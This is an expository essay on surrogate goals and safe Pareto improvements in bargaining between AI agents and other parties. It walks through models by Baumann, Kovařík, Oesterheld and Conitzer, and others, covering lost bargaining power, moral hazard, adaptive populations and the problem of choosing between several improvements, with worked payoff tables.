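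| Threatener's utility from vulnerability x | Attitude to risk | Average vulnerability the surrogate goal must exceed, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| x² | Likes a gamble | 0.61 times |
| x | Indifferent to risk | 1 times |
| √x | Somewhat cautious | 1.28 times |
| 1 − 1/x | Dreads a target that hardly cares | 2.72 times |

A threatener who is indifferent to risk needs only a tiny inducement to target a surrogate goal, and one who likes risk would accept a surrogate goal that is less vulnerable on average. But the most cautious threatener in the table wants one nearly three times as vulnerable as the original goal, or about 55 times as vulnerable if the standard deviation is 2. Baumann thought a target could more easily change how vulnerable its surrogate goal seems on average than how uncertain threateners are about it. If so, the loss of bargaining power could be severe, but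 he did not know whether real threateners are like this.

### What the threatener knows and the target does not

The robber probably knows more than the merchant about how much he would lose by carrying out each threat. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann modelled the consequences with a simple game. If the target gives in, it loses R and the threatener gains R. If the target refuses, the threatener either drops the threat, and both get 0, or carries it out, and the target loses T and the threatener loses C. T is larger than R, so the target would rather give in than suffer the threat.

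If both sides know that carrying out the threat has a cost C above zero, the threatener has nothing to gain by following through, so the target refuses and the threatener does nothing. To get credible threats, Baumann replaced C with a payoff θ that only the threatener knows. This payoff may be positive, for example because following through builds a useful reputation. The threatener carries out the threat if θ is at least 0, so the target gives in if R is less than P(θ ≥ 0)·T, where P(θ ≥ 0) is the probability that the threatener would follow through. Otherwise the target refuses and sometimes suffers the harm.

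Now add a surrogate goal that threateners fully believe in. Carrying out the original threat gives the threatener θₒ and does T of harm to the target. Carrying out the surrogate threat gives the threatener θₛ and does no harm. The threatener chooses whichever threat is better to carry out. If p is the probability that the threatener follows through, the surrogate goal improves the target's average payoff by

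p · T · P(θₛ > θₒ).

Against this, the threatener gets more out of the bargaining when the surrogate threat is cheaper. Baumann's α measures how credible the threat is, from 0 to 1, and has nothing to do with the cost ratio that the agenda calls α. If there is no deal, the parties expect payoffs of −αT and −αC. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that maximises the product of the two sides' gains from a deal, then sets the concession at

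R = α(T − C)/2.

Each unit that the threatener saves on carrying out the threat therefore raises the concession by α/2. If T is 100 and α is 0.5, for example, a fall in C from 40 to 4 raises the concession from 15 to 24. Averaged over everything the target does not know, the loss is

(α/2) · E[(θₛ − θₒ)⁺],

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

Baumann's example draws θₒ and θₛ independently from bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The first has an average of 0 and the second an average of μ, so a higher μ means a more threatener-friendly surrogate goal. To see how the gain and the loss compare, suppose p is 0.1 and α is 0.5, and compare a harm of 25 with a harm of 1.5:

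| μ | Chance of deflecting the threat | Average excess, E[(θₛ − θₒ)⁺] | Net gain if T = 25 | Net gain if T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.11 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.60 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.05 | 1.79 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 3.01 | 1.71 | −0.60 |

Raising μ from 0 to 2 nearly doubles the chance of deflection but more than triples the average excess. If the harm is large, the extra deflection is worth the larger excess until μ is slightly above 2. If the harm is small, every surrogate goal likely to deflect the threat leaves the target worse off.

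Baumann concluded that, depending on T, p and α, a target might not find any degree of threatener-friendliness worthwhile. Strictly, though, some degree is always worthwhile in his own example. If μ is low enough, the threatener chooses the surrogate goal only in the rare cases where it is cheaper, and then usually by a small margin. In those cases the target avoids the whole harm T and gives up very little, so it gains slightly on net. With a harm of 1.5 and μ at −3, the gain is 0.0004 and the surrogate goal deflects one threat in fifty or sixty. Any fixed cost of adopting the goal, such as the effort of making it credible, would wipe out that gain, so in practice Baumann's conclusion holds for small harms.

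The trade-off is much milder if the two costs move together. If θₒ and θₛ have a correlation of 0.95 instead of being independent, the target can deflect 92 percent of threats with an average excess of 0.46 instead of 2.05. This supports Baumann's earlier advice to choose a surrogate goal that becomes easier or harder to threaten along with the original one.

The model also holds p fixed, although a threatener with two possible threats is more likely to have one worth carrying out. If each threat independently has a 16 percent chance of being worth carrying out, the chance that at least one is worth it is 29 percent. A target facing a harm of five times R would refuse at 16 percent and give in at 29 percent. The surrogate goal could therefore lead the target to make concessions it otherwise wouldn't have made, unless it had committed to responding as before.

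All these losses come from threats already made, because the game starts when the target has to respond and leaves out the threatener's earlier choice of whether to make a threat. The game therefore measures how much more the target concedes each time, but not how many more threats the target faces.

### How many extra threats cancel the gain

The number of extra threats that a target can tolerate depends on how much it loses from each one. In the merchant example, let T be the harm from being shot. The merchant loses an average of qR + (1 − q)eT per threat without the surrogate goal, but only qR with it if every robber switches to toy guns.

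Suppose the merchant gives in 80 percent of the time, R is 10, e is 0.5 and T is 1,000. The average loss per threat falls from 108 to 8, so the number of threats would have to rise 13.5-fold to cancel the gain. If T is only 20, the loss falls from 10 to 8, and a 1.25-fold rise is enough. The willingness to give in matters as well:

| Chance that the merchant gives in | Break-even rise if T = 1,000 | Break-even rise if T = 20 |
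|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51-fold | 2-fold |
| 80% | 13.5-fold | 1.25-fold |
| 95% | 3.6-fold | 1.05-fold |

A merchant who nearly always gives in to robbers gains little from a surrogate goal, because they seldom carry out their threats anyway, but could lose a lot if the goal attracts new robbers.

Larger demands lower these figures further. If robbers with toy guns ask for 12 instead of 10, and the merchant still gives in 80 percent of the time, the average loss per threat is 9.6. The break-even rise in threats is then 11.25-fold for the large harm and only 1.04-fold for the small one.

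Whether threats would multiply like this depends on how many people the cost of an original threat had been deterring. At an 80 percent chance of concession, a real gun is worth using for any robber whose cost of using it is below 80. Suppose there are 100 potential robbers, all of whom can use a toy gun at little cost. If 50 of them could already use a real gun for less than 80, the number of threats at most doubles, and the merchant is still far better off with the surrogate goal when T is 1,000. If only 5 could, threats may rise 20-fold, and the merchant would have done better without the surrogate goal, even though that meant sometimes being shot. Neither of Baumann's 2019 models includes an estimate of how many people the cost deters. He thought that preventing very bad outcomes could still outweigh the loss of bargaining power when T is large, but that argument also requires that the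 number of threats not grow too much.

A robber may also threaten the same merchant repeatedly, because a merchant hit by a toy gun, unlike one killed with a real gun, survives to be threatened again. If the merchant's policy makes toy-gun threats profitable, the robber can keep making them, so the total number of threats can rise even if no new robbers appear.

Baumann suggested a more ambitious version in which the threatened outcome is very good by the target's original goals. In the example with an 80 percent chance of concession, robbers carry out one threat in ten. If each threat carried out were worth 80 to the merchant, that would make up for the average loss of 8, and extra threats would not leave the merchant worse off. But Baumann thought this version particularly brittle, and it would give the merchant an obvious reason to start refusing.

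## The case that harmless conflict makes both sides bargain harder

A surrogate goal may change the merchant's behaviour as well as the robbers', although in the toy-gun example the merchant gave in as often as before. A merchant who plans to adopt a surrogate goal next month knows that refusing a robber will soon be harmless, and can spend the month hiring stubborn guards or publicly swearing never to pay.

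This is the main objection in Vojtěch Kovařík's *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals*, a 2021 report funded by the Center on Long-Term Risk. Kovařík argued that an SPI works fully as intended only if the parties act as if SPIs did not exist. They must choose their bargaining policies, and make every earlier decision that shapes those policies, as though a clash would still be a disaster. If they expect a clash to be harmless, the target has reason to ignore threats it would otherwise have taken seriously, and the threatener has reason to make threats it would otherwise not have risked.

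CLR's 2026 agenda compares this with moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risk. A driver who is fully insured against theft has little reason to buy a better lock. Similarly, an SPI makes failed bargaining less harmful to the parties, so they have less reason to moderate their demands.

### The caravan and the bandits

Kovařík illustrated the objection with bandits who demand some of a caravan's goods at gunpoint. The caravan can give in or resist. By default it gives in, and each side gets a payoff of 3. Under the SPI, the bandits carry water guns, and the caravan responds as it would to real guns.

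The bandits and the guards on the road follow instructions. The caravan's owner decides whether the guards give in or resist, and the bandits' chief decides which guns to bring. These are the payoffs, with the owner's first:

| Owner ↓ / Chief → | Real guns | Water guns (SPI) |
|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | 3, 3 | 4, *a* |
| **Resist** | −2, *b* | 9, −1 |

The argument requires only that *a* is above 3 and *b* is below −1. The chief then prefers water guns whatever the owner decides, and so chooses them. The owner gets 9 by resisting water guns and 4 by giving in, so the owner tells the guards to resist. "Resist, use the SPI" is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone.

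Replacing real guns with water guns makes both sides better off as long as the owner's instructions stay the same, so it is an SPI for any fixed policy. But the owner changes the instructions, and the caravan resists instead of giving in, which lowers the bandits' payoff from 3 to −1.

This reverses the earlier worry that less harmful threats attract more robbers. Here, harmless conflict makes robbery unprofitable because the target gives in less often. The outcome depends on how far the target changes its policy. In the toy-gun example, robbers profited if the merchant gave in more than one time in six, so a merchant who used to give in half the time would have to give in at most a third as often to keep them away.

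The chief and the owner may not reach the equilibrium. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni doubts that equilibrium is a good guide to bargaining between AI systems that can make conditional commitments. One side could avoid a clash by looking at the other's program before choosing its own. But the other program might be written to demand more from anyone who looked first, so both sides may prefer to commit while still uncertain.

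Kovařík's objection survives this criticism, because the owner needs only a rough guess about the bandits. If *s* is the probability that they bring water guns, the owner's average payoffs are

- resist: 9*s* − 2(1 − *s*) = 11*s* − 2
- give in: 4*s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 + *s*

The two are equal when *s* is one half, so an owner who thinks water guns are more likely than not should resist. If the guess is wrong, the caravan gets into a real gunfight that would not have happened by default.

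### When the bandits can leave

Kovařík argued more generally that nobody can tell whether an SPI helps by studying the threat alone, because the answer also depends on whether the parties will meet again, what they know about each other, and whether they have had time to adjust to the SPI.

Suppose the bandits can give up robbery and become farmers. Farming must be worth less than 3 to them, or they would not have become bandits. But if it is worth more than −1, they will give up robbery once caravans start to resist. The SPI then ends the threats, which is good for the caravans but leaves the bandits worse off than they were by default.

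Now suppose the armed men are rangers who charge caravans for passage but also keep the road safe, so everyone suffers if they leave. Let both sides get 0 once the rangers have gone. The rangers still prefer leaving to staying for −1, so they leave, the caravan's payoff falls from 3 to 0, and both sides lose. A single owner might foresee this and keep paying. But if there are many owners, each may hope the others will pay, because one refusal would not drive the rangers away.

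The rangers' charge works much like a tax. Kovařík asked whether a safe Pareto improvement could help with harmful threats without disrupting useful ones, such as the threats that taxation and policing rely on, and left the question open.

### When one side chooses first

The result changes again if the owner can see which guns the bandits have chosen before setting the caravan's policy. The owner will resist water guns and give in to real ones. The chief therefore expects −1 from water guns and 3 from real guns, and chooses real guns. Both sides get their default payoff of 3, and nobody uses the SPI.

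If the owner commits first, the chief faces a caravan that will resist whatever happens. Water guns are then the chief's less bad choice, and the payoffs are 9 and −1.

The worst case is when each side believes it chose first. They can reason about each other long before they meet, so the dates of their decisions may not show who did. The chief keeps the real guns, expecting the owner to give in in response. The owner tells the guards to resist, expecting the chief to switch to water guns in response. The bandits then shoot people with real guns, as Kovařík pointed out in an online discussion of the report. This is one way an SPI could lead threateners to carry out threats, a possibility the report had asked about.

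Such fears do not always stop parties from joining an SPI. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, players would want to take part if they were certain nobody would punish them for it.

### Populations that adapt

Kovařík worried most about a world in which many people and institutions use AI agents that deal with each other repeatedly. They may not calculate anything in advance, but they will tend to keep the policies that have worked and drop the others.

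In the caravan game, bandits do better with water guns whether caravans resist or give in, so water guns spread. Once more than half the bandits carry them, caravans that resist do better than caravans that give in. If 90 percent carry them, resisting is worth 7.9 on average and giving in is worth 3.9. An owner who keeps giving in on principle will do worse than competitors with more aggressive agents.

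The bandits would be better off if none of them had adopted the SPI, but a single gang cannot get back to a payoff of 3 by using real guns again, because by then most caravans resist those too.

The transition may also be violent. Suppose 60 percent of bandits carry water guns, 60 percent of caravans resist, and the two meet at random. Real gunfights break out in 24 percent of encounters, compared with none by default. The gunfights disappear only when nearly all the bandits have switched to water guns.

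Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the online discussion that bandits might tell caravans apart. One institution could build a reputation for using the SPI. Bandits would then bring toy guns for its caravans and real guns for everyone else's, and the institution would outcompete its rivals. Shah assumed that bandits would keep threatening everyone about equally often, which requires toy-gun threats to stay nearly as costly as real ones.

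Kovařík replied that whether a caravan uses the SPI and whether it resists are separate properties. Bandits may know from a caravan's reputation that it treats toy guns like real ones. But they also need to know whether it resists more often than it would if SPIs didn't exist, and Kovařík thought they could not find that out, at least where humans are involved.

### Dealing with the same bandits again

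If the same caravan and bandits meet regularly, the bandits can punish a change of policy. Suppose they use water guns for as long as the caravan gives in, but go back to real guns for good once it resists. The owner can get 4 every time by keeping the old policy, or 9 once and 3 every time after that. If *δ* is the chance of another meeting after each one, keeping the old policy is at least as good if

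4/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 9 + 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which means that *δ* has to be at least 5/6. The two sides therefore need to expect an average of six meetings or more, counting the present one.

This calculation favours the SPI because the caravan always gives in by default, so the bandits notice the first time it resists. But many targets already refuse some threats. Suppose the business agent in the advertising example started giving in 50 percent of the time instead of 60. The rival would need to see roughly a hundred threats to be fairly confident that anything had changed.

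Punishment can also fall on parties that followed the rules. Shah noted that a single caravan might break the rule about toy guns and cause the bandits to return to real ones, which would hurt the caravans that had obeyed the rule.

Repeated dealings create another problem if the parties are unsure of each other's preferences, because a party that agrees to an SPI may reveal its own. For example, an owner who eagerly agrees to water guns may reveal how much the caravan fears a gunfight. Kovařík therefore expected that parties might sometimes turn down an SPI that would help them, to mislead the other side.

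### Who picks the negotiator

Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer knew about the condition Kovařík described, although their paper said little about it. He agreed that it could be a serious problem. Suppose someone plans to let an AI system manage their resources in 20 years, and to give it a surrogate goal. If that plan changes many of their decisions in the meantime, including how they train the system, the system will not bargain as it would have by default.

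But Oesterheld thought the condition was realistic in other cases. An agent might change its own goals immediately, so that the new goals guide all its later decisions. The SPI might apply only to one isolated interaction. Or the parties might leave everything to representatives, who only have to act as they would in a world without SPIs.

He gave the example of two people who send lawyers to bargain for them. Each client signs a contract to pay their lawyer only in proportion to how well the lawyer does in the modified game. The lawyers may know that their clients do not care about water guns, but they lose money if someone fires one, so they have reason to take the threat seriously. A client can beg a lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer has a financial reason to ignore this.

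The clients still decide whom to hire, and the Demand Game shows how much that can matter. By default, each country's commission demands the desert one time in four. Suppose Bobbesia keeps such a commission, while Aliceland considers appointing hardliners who always demand. Aliceland's average payoffs are:

| Aliceland's commission | Without the SPI | With the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Demands one time in four | 0.75 | 1 |
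| Always demands | 0.75 | 1.75 |

Without the SPI, Aliceland gains nothing from sending hardliners, because the extra wars cancel out the extra victories. With the SPI, sending hardliners raises Aliceland's average payoff from 1 to 1.75. Both commissions still score a clash at −3, but Aliceland's parliament knows that a clash is really worth 1. Bobbesia's average payoff falls to 0.25, less than the 0.75 it would have had without any SPI.

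Bobbesia may respond by appointing hardliners too. Both commissions then demand every time, and each country gets 1. There is still no war as long as the SPI works. But if it fails, perhaps because of an error in one country's instructions, war is certain. If the SPI fails with probability *f*, each country's average payoff is

(1 − *f*) × 1 + *f* × (−3) = 1 − 4*f*.

This is below the original 0.75 if *f* is more than 1/16, so after hardening, an unreliable SPI can make the countries worse off on average. It could not have done so with the original commissions, because a failure would only have returned the countries to the default.

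Oesterheld acknowledged that a client might be tempted to hire a more aggressive lawyer, but he thought many people would use their usual one, and he doubted that they could easily judge how aggressive different lawyers are. Kovařík suspected that people are better at judging this than they realise, and that the legal profession may already favour aggressive lawyers. He was more hopeful about one-off events, where such pressures have had less time to take effect.

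An AI system with a surrogate goal resembles the lawyer, since it really does mind the surrogate threat. CLR therefore thinks it matters whether the AI adopts the goal before anyone decides what to demand. If it does, an agent with something to lose from the surrogate threat chooses the demands, rather than someone the threat can't harm. CLR hopes to find out whether a developer could reassure other parties by giving an AI a surrogate goal and then delegating everything to it. The other parties could check the change of goal directly, which may be easier than checking how the AI would have bargained without it.

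### Two promises about toy guns

Shah mainly disagreed with Kovařík about what the caravan promises. In Shah's version, the caravan commits on its own to treat toy guns exactly like real ones. Anyone hit by a toy gun must fall over and play dead until the robbery ends, and the caravan must be as likely to resist a toy gun as a real one.

Kovařík objected that the caravan would then have a reason to resist more. Shah answered that the whole point is to commit not to do this, and then to keep the commitment. He compared it with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player not to take a smaller prize beside it. Once the box is full, the player would gain by taking both prizes, but the predictor leaves the box empty for players who would do that. Similarly, bandits have no reason to bring toy guns to a caravan that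 would toughen its policy in response. Shah thought the caravan's incentive to resist more was a reason to build agents that keep their policy, and was no more an objection to SPIs than the gain from taking both prizes is an objection to leaving the smaller one.

It turned out that the two had different promises in mind:

- **Equal treatment.** The caravan will respond to toy guns in the same way as to real guns.
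- **Keeping the old policy.** The caravan will work out how often it should resist if only real guns existed, and will resist toy guns exactly that often.

An owner can promise to treat toy guns and real guns alike, and still keep that promise while telling the caravan to resist everyone. Bandits who bring toy guns then get −1, whereas they could have had 3 if they had never accepted the SPI. Keeping the old policy rules this out, because the right policy would be to give in if only real guns existed. Shah therefore thought that bandits should bring toy guns only if the caravan promises to keep the old policy. CLR later called a similar condition foreknowledge independence.

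Kovařík agreed with all of this, but he could only see how to make the promise of equal treatment. To promise to keep its old policy, the caravan would have to know what it would have done in a world without SPIs. That world's history might be so different that it is hard to say who would own the caravan, let alone what policy they would choose.

Kovařík did think that an extremely powerful AI system could more realistically promise to keep the old policy. Shah had been thinking of such a system, one that acted for all of humanity and might have to deal with other civilisations. But Shah also agreed that a system that capable might invent SPIs, or something better, without help, and that this would make working on them now less useful.

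Kovařík and Shah still disagreed about how much the objection matters. Kovařík expected SPIs to fail in more settings than people might think, especially where many institutions compete through AI agents. Shah accepted that using SPIs in the real world is tricky, but didn't consider that an objection to them.

### Keeping part of the stakes real

Insurers reduce moral hazard by making customers pay part of any loss. An SPI can do something similar. In the caravan game, the owner bargains harder because resisting water guns is worth 9 and giving in only 4. If the agreement made an owner who resists destroy goods worth more than 5, giving in would again be the better choice. Resisting could still be worth almost 4, compared with −2 in a real gunfight.

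The SPI for Chicken follows this approach by halving what a driver can gain or lose by daring, so the drivers have no new reason to dare. But this cannot work in the Demand Game if the two countries can only destroy payoffs or transfer them to each other. Every outcome of the armed contest except war already gives them a combined payoff of 2, the most they can get. An SPI therefore has to keep the payoffs of those outcomes the same, including 0 and 2 for each country. A rescaling that keeps those two payoffs fixed cannot change any other payoff, so a clash has to remain as bad as war, at −3.

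Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoided this problem by bringing in an outside investor, and showed that their method works in almost any game whose total payoff varies between outcomes. The investor pays both players a fixed price in advance for a contract whose payout depends on how the game ends. In the Demand Game, for example, the countries could agree to send only their leaders, and each could promise to pay the investor 4 if both demand. A harmless clash is worth 1 to each country, so after this payment each is left with −3, the same as in a war.

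If each country demands one time in four, the investor collects 8 one time in sixteen and would break even by paying each country 0.25. Each country's average then rises from 0.75 to 1, the same as with the harmless copy. The countries do not have to agree on how likely a clash is, because any price above zero leaves both better off in every outcome. Each parliament also has a real reason to fear a clash, so neither has to pretend to fear one.

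But Kovařík's problem returns if the parliaments choose their commissions before they sell the contract. If Aliceland appoints hardliners, both sides will demand one time in four, and an investor who knows this would pay each country up to 1. Aliceland's average would again be 1.75. To avoid this, the countries have to agree on a price that doesn't depend on whom they appoint, and do so before they appoint anyone. Aliceland would then gain nothing by appointing hardliners, but the investor would profit from every clash and might try to provoke one.

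## The case that parties must now bargain over which improvement to use

Two countries that keep their demands unchanged still have to choose an SPI. In the original Demand Game the choice is easy, because only one SPI changes anything. Many disputes have several such SPIs, and each divides the benefit differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this choice the SPI selection problem. Parties who cannot agree on who gets the desert may not agree on an SPI either. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether the parties would just face the same coordination problem again.

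### Two ways to replace one war

Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the problem by adding another unarmed action to the Demand Game. It works like sending the country's leader to demand the desert, except that if both countries use it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. The countries can now replace war either with both leaders demanding the desert, which gives each country 1, or with Aliceland annexing it, which gives Aliceland 2 and Bobbesia 0.

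| | Payoffs if both commissions demand | Average payoffs if each demands one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| No SPI | −3, −3 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Even version | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland version | 2, 0 | 1.06, 0.94 |

Both versions are SPIs, since each country does better under either one than in a war. But Aliceland prefers its own version and Bobbesia prefers the even one.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, considers it a strength of SPIs that agents do not have to agree on what is fair. That is true of the desert, which the commissions still contest as before. But choosing between the two versions raises the question of fairness again, with less at stake. Whenever the commissions clash, an SPI saves each country at least 3, and the countries disagree about only 1.

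### When a country cannot tell which SPI it prefers

A country may not know which SPI to ask for. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a version of the Demand Game in which one SPI mostly improves on war and another mostly improves on the other three outcomes. To compare them, a country has to estimate how likely war is. SPIs were attractive because they made such estimates unnecessary, but that is true only when a country compares an SPI with the default, not with another SPI.

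*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a dispute that can show this with numbers. Two countries, here called North and South, both claim part of a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can send its navy or merely announce its claim. If only one sends its navy, it wins control, and if both do, they fight. As in Chicken, the countries can write their choices on paper and let a binding agreement turn them into real actions. The agreement can use outcomes that the countries would never reach by default, such as one country taking the whole seaway, so it can improve on every default outcome.

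Sauerberg and Oesterheld's agreement treats the countries alike. It multiplies each default payoff by 0.6 and adds 2. But the countries could also use a tilted agreement, which multiplies each payoff by 0.8, then adds 2 for North and only 1 for South:

| What the countries write | Default payoffs (North, South) | Even agreement | Tilted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 3.6, 2.6 |
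| Only North sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 6, 1 |
| Only South sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | −6, −7 |

South never does better under the tilted agreement, so it will ask for the even one. North's preference depends on how often both countries send their navies. The tilted agreement gives North 1 more if it alone sends its navy and 0.4 more if neither country does, but 2 less if both do. In the symmetric equilibrium, both send their navies at once about 5 percent of the time, and North does about 0.3 better on average with the tilted agreement. If both would instead send their navies half the time, and each would send its navy alone a quarter of the time, North does 0.75 worse with it.

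In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), Oesterheld and Conitzer studied rules for deducing that one game is safely better than another. They proved that the rules are complete under natural assumptions about how players treat related games, meaning that the rules find every ranking that follows from those assumptions. If complete rules rank neither agreement above the other, North cannot choose by reasoning further from the same assumptions and has to estimate some probabilities.

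### The Wingman Dilemma

Kovařík's example of the selection problem has two friends who both want to be the cool guy, while the other acts as wingman:

| First friend ↓ / Second friend → | Wingman | Cool guy |
|---|---|---|
| **Wingman** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **Cool guy** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Neither friend has anything to lose by trying to be the cool guy, because being wingman to a cool guy is also worth 0. A clash is therefore quite likely, and an SPI that replaces it could be worth a lot.

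The friends can replace the clash with a lottery. With probability *p* the first friend gets to be the cool guy, and otherwise the second friend does, so their average payoffs are

3*p* and 3(1 − *p*).

Neither friend can do worse than 0 in the lottery, so every value of *p* gives an SPI. (The friends could also improve on the outcome in which both act as wingman, but Kovařík noted that this would not change the point.)

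To choose between these SPIs, each friend submits a program that claims a share of the 3. If the claims add up to 3 or less, the programs pick a lottery that satisfies both claims. If the claims add up to more than 3, both programs play cool guy and the friends get nothing. This is essentially the Nash Demand Game, a standard model of bargaining over a fixed sum.

Any two claims that add up to exactly 3 are an equilibrium. The friends might claim 1.5 each, but 2.9 and 0.1 would be just as stable, because a friend who claimed more would get nothing and one who claimed less would get less. The friends' original game had several equilibria and no rule for choosing between them, and this new game has the same problem.

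They can also fail in the same way. Suppose each friend expects the other to claim either 1 or 1.5, and gets exactly what they claim if the claims are compatible. Claiming 1.5 is then certain to succeed, while claiming 2 succeeds only if the other friend claims 1. Claiming 2 is better on average if the chance of that is above three quarters. If both friends think it is, both claim 2 and they clash.

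### Outcomes that an SPI has to leave alone

An SPI must leave efficient outcomes unchanged, however unequal they are. Even parties that agree on an SPI may therefore end up with outcomes that both would have preferred, beforehand, to rule out.

The game that Oesterheld and Conitzer used to illustrate this limit gives each player three strategies, called a, b and c:

| What the players choose | Payoffs |
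|---|---|
| Both choose a | −5 each |
| One chooses a, the other b | 4 for the player who chose a, 0 for the other |
| Both choose b | 1 each |
| Both choose c | 3 each |
| Only one chooses c | −100 for that player, 10 for the other |

Representatives will never play c, because a and b both strictly dominate it. The players might want to order them to play c, which would give each player 3, but this would leave a player who was going to get 4 worse off. Every safe Pareto improvement (SPI) therefore has to preserve both (4, 0) and (0, 4).

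Suppose each of these lopsided outcomes happens with probability *p*. The best an SPI can do for both players equally is to turn everything else into (3, 3), which gives each an average of

3(1 − 2*p*) + 4*p* = 3 − 2*p*.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each representative plays *a* with probability 3/8, so *p* is about 0.23. The SPI then raises each player's average payoff from 0.63 to 2.53, which is most of what they could gain if (3, 3) were guaranteed. If the representatives always reach one of the lopsided outcomes, *p* is 0.5 and the SPI adds nothing.

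Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved a stricter limit for agreements like the one over the seaway, which rescale the real payoffs instead of giving representatives false scores. If a two-player game has two or more different default payoffs that are efficient, no such agreement is an SPI, for the same reason that rescaling could not soften the war in the Demand Game. The limit no longer applies if both players can credibly reveal how they would have played and commit to act on it. They can then replace the inefficient outcomes one by one, so an SPI exists whenever the default might lead to an inefficient outcome.

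Kovařík made a related point with a game in which players each pick a point on a curve of efficient divisions and get nothing if their picks differ. No SPI removes any point on the curve, so the players still have to bargain over which one to pick. Oesterheld replied that an SPI could at least eliminate the outcomes in which they get nothing. He considered both this remaining bargaining problem and the selection problem to be limitations of SPIs, not objections to them, just as failing to cure cancer is no objection to the smallpox vaccine.

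### Insisting and accepting

Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that choosing an SPI is difficult, but argue that a party can benefit without solving that problem. It can accept whatever SPI the other side demands, as long as nobody could safely improve on that SPI. This condition rules out wasteful choices, such as replacing a war with a smaller war.

The extended Demand Game shows how well this works. Suppose each country either insists on its favourite version or accepts whatever the other names. If both accept, their instructions need some way to break the tie, which Oesterheld and Conitzer thought a lesser problem. Here the countries toss a coin. If both insist, they return to the default. The choice matters only when both commissions demand the desert, and in that case the payoffs are:

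| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Insists on the even version | Accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Insists on the Aliceland version** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Accepts** | 1, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 |

Each country would like to insist while the other accepts, so this contest is much like the original one. But a country that insists gains only 0.5 if the other accepts, while if both insist, Aliceland loses 4 and Bobbesia loses 3. Aliceland should therefore insist only if the chance that Bobbesia accepts is above 8/9, and Bobbesia only if the chance that Aliceland accepts is above 6/7. These thresholds don't depend on how often the commissions clash, so the countries can use them without predicting how the desert dispute would go.

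If both countries insist anyway, they lose only the benefit of the SPI. Their commissions still clash only one time in sixteen, and each country averages 0.75, the same as if nobody had thought of SPIs. In this case Oesterheld is right to call selection a limitation.

But the result depends on what the commissions are instructed to do when the two sides name different SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer left that question open. DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs go back to the default. If each country instead instructs its commission to make the armed demand whenever the other country's instruction doesn't match its own, any disagreement about SPIs leads to war. Kovařík's programs have a similar flaw, since friends with incompatible claims are certain to clash, when by default one of them might have given way. A harsh instruction does discourage insisting, because Aliceland would have to be more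 than 99 percent sure that Bobbesia would accept for insisting to be worthwhile. But if both countries insist, each gets −3 instead of an average of 0.75.

The result also depends on the countries' demands. If both have appointed hardliners, failing to agree on an SPI returns them to the default, which means certain war. If this happens more than one time in sixteen and they use the even version the rest of the time, they are worse off on average than without SPIs, as with an SPI that fails because of an error. Selection is then a real objection, because failing to agree leaves the countries worse off than if they had never considered an SPI.

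### What an accepting party gives up

If Bobbesia accepts the Aliceland version, it gets 1 less in each clash than it would under the even version. That is a small loss to accept for avoiding war. Oesterheld and Conitzer also noted that in many cases, every SPI that nobody can safely improve benefits all the players.

Their policy can do much worse if the countries can replace war with a lottery over any of the game's outcomes. Aliceland could then name a lottery in which it invades an unarmed Bobbesia 60 percent of the time (5, −5) and takes the desert unopposed the rest of the time (2, 0). The average payoffs are 3.8 for Aliceland and −3 for Bobbesia. Bobbesia does no worse than in a war, so this is an SPI. Nobody can safely improve on it, because any lottery better for Bobbesia would be worse for Aliceland. If Bobbesia accepts any such SPI, it would have to accept this one and would gain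 nothing from it.

Aliceland would also have a new reason to provoke clashes, since a clash would now be worth 3.8 to it and an outright victory only 2. A party that plans to be accommodating should therefore set a minimum it will not go below. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that their partial solution, which guarantees each player a certain minimum payoff, does not require a player to comply with whatever SPI the other demands.

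A reputation for accepting any SPI can also backfire. It helps a country when there is only one SPI, but when there are several, others can safely insist on their favourites because they expect the country to accept.

### Choices that stand out

Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest that the parties might settle on a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it. In a symmetric game, a symmetric SPI is a natural candidate. The two countries are in the same position in the armed contest over the desert, so both might choose the version that favors neither without discussing it. Kovařík thought tossing a fair coin was an equally obvious solution for the friends, but he expected other disputes to be harder.

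One reason is that an unequal dispute can have more than one focal point. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a lottery that gives a disputed territory to each side with the probability that it would have won a war. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to each side, a war would cost each of them 3, and the stronger side would win 70 percent of the time:

| | Stronger side's average | Weaker side's average |
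|---|---|---|
| War | 4 | 0 |
| Lottery that matches the odds of victory | 7 | 3 |
| Fair coin | 5 | 5 |

Both lotteries are better than war for both sides, and both are easy to defend. The stronger side can argue that a peaceful substitute for war should copy the result of the war, while the weaker side can argue that an equal chance is the only neutral rule. If each side finds its own argument obvious, it may expect the other to give way, and the two will name different SPIs.

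### Refusing a good offer

As Kovařík expected, a party may also refuse an SPI that would help it, because refusing may mislead the other side into thinking it has to make a better offer next time.

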